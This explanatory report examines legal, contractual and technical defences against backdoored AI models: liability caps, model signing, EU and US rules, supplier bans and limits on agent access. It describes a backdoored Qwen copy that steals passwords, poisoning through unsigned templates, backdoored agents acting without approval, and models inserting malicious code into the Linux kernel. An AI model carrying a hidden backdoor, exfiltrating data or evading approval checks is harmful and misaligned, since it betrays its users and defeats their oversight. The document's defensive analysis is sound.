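Suppose a bank paid Snoogle $200,000 for its loan classifier, the contract caps Snoogle's liability at that amount, and Snoogle then sells 1,000 loan approvals at $500 each. If $p$, the chance that Snoogle has to pay damages, is 5%, Snoogle expects to pay $10,000 and earn $500,000. The damages would have to exceed $10 million for Snoogle to expect a loss from cheating.

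Many contracts exclude fraud from the liability cap, and courts in many countries won't let a company use a cap to limit what it owes for its own deliberate wrongdoing. The bank could therefore recover more than the cap, but it would have to show that Snoogle planted the backdoor on purpose, which might be hard because models can pick up similar flaws by accident. If an intern or an intruder planted it, Snoogle would have a better argument that the cap still applies.

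### Models that come with no promises

A company that downloads a model usually gets no warranty. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences offer the model "as is" and exclude the publisher's liability. Apache 2.0 makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate acts, so a publisher who planted a backdoor might still be liable. An American company would then have to win its case and collect damages, possibly from a defendant in China.

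Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may also lack an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the customer's losses if someone else sues over the model's output. The law firm suggests human review and technical checks to compensate. Some developers write their own licences, and Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that the terms of models described as "open" vary widely. The terms can also be hard to find. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no licence file in 93.4% of the 6,664 models it checked, although a model's web page may still name a licence.

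Sellers have trouble enforcing contracts too, because they lose control of the weights once they deliver them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one response from the security company OPAQUE. The seller delivers encrypted weights, and a separate service releases the key only after the customer's machine proves that it meets the agreed conditions. The seller can also withdraw access later. This protects the seller, but most backdoor scanners need to read the weights, so the customer could be worse off if the protected machine prevents that.

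### How signing a model works

A digital signature lets a customer check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a common format for this in 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash, or fingerprint, of every file in the release. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software lists each file's path and hash in a document called a manifest.
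2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. According to OpenSSF (2025), one signature covers the whole manifest and sits in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
3. The publisher links the signature to an identity. It can use a long-term key, or it can log in to an account and get a certificate that expires soon afterwards. In the second case, a public log records the signing.
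4. The customer downloads everything, computes the hashes again, and checks the signature against the identity it expects.

If the manifest $M$ lists a hash $h_i$ for each file $f_i$, and $\sigma$ is the signature, the customer accepts the model only if

$$H(f_i)=h_i\ \text{for every file}\quad\text{and}\quad \text{Verify}(pk,M,\sigma)=\text{true}$$

where $pk$ is the publisher's public key. Changing even one weight changes that file's hash completely, so the first check fails. An attacker could write a new manifest to match the altered file, but couldn't sign it without the publisher's private key.

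The customer has to know whose signature to look for. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address. A republisher with a name one letter away from IBM's could sign an altered copy with its own account, and the signature would be valid.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the publisher's signing key or account approved exactly these files. Checking it would reveal the change if an intruder used the Lazarus technique on a stored model after the publisher had signed it. But if an insider altered the weights during training, as Tian's former colleagues accuse him of doing at ByteDance, the company would unknowingly sign the damaged model. A dishonest publisher would knowingly sign a model it had backdoored itself.

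A signature helps the customer in court, because a trainer who signed the weights can't easily claim that somebody swapped the file later. Trainers could also sign statements about the training. OpenSSF plans to add details such as the data sources and the hardware to its format, and Sharif has drafted a more ambitious internet standard that would link signed records from the training data through to the model's answers. A trainer can still lie in a signed statement, but the statement gives the customer something specific to disprove.

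### What the signature leaves out

A model's behaviour also depends on files that the publisher may not have signed, such as the template, which wraps the user's message in standard text before the model reads it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that gets past signing because many publishers sign the weights but not the templates and settings. Signing the whole release and checking the signature each time the model runs would stop that attack, but publishers on open repositories rarely do this.

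The larger gap in the protection signatures give is that many people run a compressed copy of the model, usually made by someone who is neither the developer nor the customer. Rounding 32 billion weights from 16 bits each to 4 reduces the storage they need from 64 gigabytes to 16. The developer's signature doesn't cover the rounded copy, and a signature from the person who made it only identifies that person.

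In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of compressed models in August 2026 to see whether a customer could repeat the rounding and check that the result matched. None recorded everything a customer would need. The original weights and the other necessary data were available for as many as 148 of them, but no publisher fully described how it had built the compression software, which matters because different builds round some numbers differently.

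The problem looks fairly easy to fix. With the missing settings filled in, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight compressed files from four repositories on a common type of processor. They also found one software setting that made different machines produce the same result. It increased a standard measure of the model's prediction error by only 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. However, repeating the rounding can catch only a dishonest compressor. If the developer's original weights contain a backdoor, an honestly compressed copy will still match.

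### Microsoft and Nvidia's advice

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced Microsoft and Nvidia's joint paper on October 16, 2026. The paper advises companies to establish a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people have done to it, before testing its behaviour. Help Net Security quotes the paper's reasoning: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A company should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

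Checking signatures is a sensible way to catch republishers and intruders. A backdoored copy of Qwen can pass every ordinary test, but it would fail a check against Alibaba's signature, if Alibaba had published one. Signatures help much less when the original publisher is the suspect. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) presents signing as a way to establish trust between the producers and users of models, but a signature shows who made a file, and the customer still has to decide whether to trust that company.

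In December 2026, Nvidia followed the paper with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models and reducing their risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a public safety index now uses the two companies' list of risks and tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. Such an index can help a company compare models' ordinary behaviour, but it would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

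### How widely publishers and customers use signing

NVIDIA has built signing into the publishing process for all models in its own catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signs each model when its author uploads it. The author doesn't have to manage keys, which removes one of the main excuses for not signing.

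*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers sign models, but customers' systems still don't automatically check the signatures when they download a model to run. A mismatch could therefore go unnoticed, as one did at the Caffe Model Zoo in 2017.

Information about how a model was made is even scarcer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* counted 1.9 million models on Hugging Face. Publishers named the base model for 29.6% of them and the training datasets for 7.1%, and these statements may be false.

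### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts much of the responsibility on the customer. If a bank has a loan classifier built and uses it under its own name, the law treats the bank as the system's "provider", even though Snoogle did the training. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, so the bank has to protect the system's security. Under Article 15, this includes taking measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. The Act doesn't specify a test that would satisfy this duty, and no existing test could reliably rule out a backdoor.

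Article 25 requires a company that supplies components or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing to provide the information, technical access and other assistance that the bank needs to comply. The bank could use this to insist on records of the training. People who publish free, open-source components are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models such as Qwen, but in practice a bank that downloads Qwen accepts a standard licence and never negotiates with Alibaba.

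These duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Alation (2026), a data software company, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The driver-assistance company's classifier mostly falls outside these rules because the EU regulates cars separately. A bank's fraud detector isn't high-risk because the Act makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud.

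The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though developers whose models were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Article 53 requires developers to tell companies that build on their models about each model's abilities, limits and training data, including where the data came from. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training data.

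The Act protects trade secrets by giving different groups different amounts of information. Regulators can demand detailed technical documents but must keep them confidential. Business customers get less, and the developer can protect its trade secrets in the documents it writes for them. The public gets only the summary. This is a reasonable compromise for copyright or general safety, but a customer looking for poisoned documents would need the data itself.

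Fines also go to public authorities, so they don't compensate the customer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a regulator can't undo the release of a backdoored open-weight model.

### American guidance and government contracts

American guidance is mostly voluntary. NIST's framework for managing AI risks treats overseeing other companies' components as a management responsibility, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). In 2024, the NSA, CISA and allied agencies advised organisations to check models' signatures and hashes, and to inspect imported models in a separate, secure environment before using them. Such guidance is good practice, but it gives a private customer no legal claim against a trainer.

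The government can demand more when it is the customer. Alation describes a purchasing rule from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The rule distinguishes contractors that build a model from those that host or configure it, and sets documentation requirements for each role based on NIST's framework. A contractor that misidentifies its role could lose the contract or face liability. Such a rule could help with a product like Cursor's Composer 2, because each of the two companies that trained it would have to document its own part. The rule still relies on contractors to describe their work honestly.

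### Should customers bar trainers from some countries?

Some governments would rather exclude suppliers they distrust than try to inspect their models. For example, the House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* reported that the White House was considering wider limits, although the officials the article mentions were concerned about stolen American technology, not backdoors.

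The best argument for exclusion is that customers can't reliably detect a backdoor, so they should consider who has a motive to plant one. A government may be able to force a company in its territory to cooperate in secret, and a customer abroad is unlikely to obtain the company's records through a court. A hostile state might also wait years to use a trigger once.

Choosing models by country of origin can reduce the risk of a backdoor, even though any trainer can plant one. Suppose an agency believes that 1 in 500 models from one country has a backdoor, and 1 in 5,000 from another. Buying only from the second country would cut the risk by 90%. But nobody has the evidence to estimate either rate, because there is no confirmed case of a trainer planting a backdoor in a commercial model.

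A model's label is also a poor guide to where its weights came from. Cisco points out that public documents show some of Nvidia's Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. A rule that barred Alibaba but accepted anything from Nvidia would let those models through, along with anything in the Qwen weights that survived Nvidia's further training. A stricter rule could cover every model descended from a banned one, but then the agency would have to identify the descendants. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit can help by comparing two models' weights for patterns that usually survive fine-tuning. It can show that two models are related, but not whether either has a backdoor.

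A ban on foreign developers wouldn't stop domestic insiders, or a stranger who republishes an altered copy of an American model. It might also push customers from open-weight models towards closed ones, which outside researchers can't examine. Nvidia argues that blanket restrictions on advanced open models would weaken cyber defence and make everyone dependent on a few closed providers. Nvidia has an obvious interest, as it sells chips to people who run open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

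Excluding certain suppliers makes most sense for a defence ministry, which has determined enemies and can afford the alternatives. A travel company has less reason to fear a foreign state, and giving up a cheap model would hurt it more. Both would still need a way to limit the damage if the model they chose turned out to be malicious.

### Limiting what the model can do

A backdoor can do only as much harm as the model's access and use allow. ProjectDiscovery's password-stealing version of Qwen, for example, would have sent an attacker nothing if its user had kept the passwords off the machine or let the machine connect only to approved addresses.

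Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* describes similar advice in Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report. Each agent should have its own identity, a named person responsible for it, and only the access it needs, for a limited time. Microsoft found that companies rarely revoke access that agents no longer need. In 90 days of data from AI systems on its cloud service, 52% of attack activity involved malicious links passed through the output of models and tools, which is another reason to restrict where an agent can connect.

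Microsoft calls too much dependence on human approval "a systemic risk", partly because the AI system itself often decides when to ask for it. A backdoored agent could act without asking. The company should therefore enforce the approval requirement in separate software, so that the agent can't send money or publish code until a person approves.

Restricting access doesn't help when the harm comes through the model's normal output. The models that AISLE tested put potentially malicious code into the Linux kernel while doing their assigned job, so somebody has to review the code. A carmaker could check its sign classifier's output against a map of known stop signs and have the car slow down when they disagree. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend several controls that a company can update quickly, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude that no single safeguard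 is enough.

The bank could let the classifier approve loans only up to $20,000 and send larger ones to an employee. Snoogle's clients could then take out many small loans, and 50 bad ones would still cost the bank up to $1 million. So the bank would also need a daily limit on automatic approvals, and someone to investigate if borrowers started defaulting more often than the classifier predicted.
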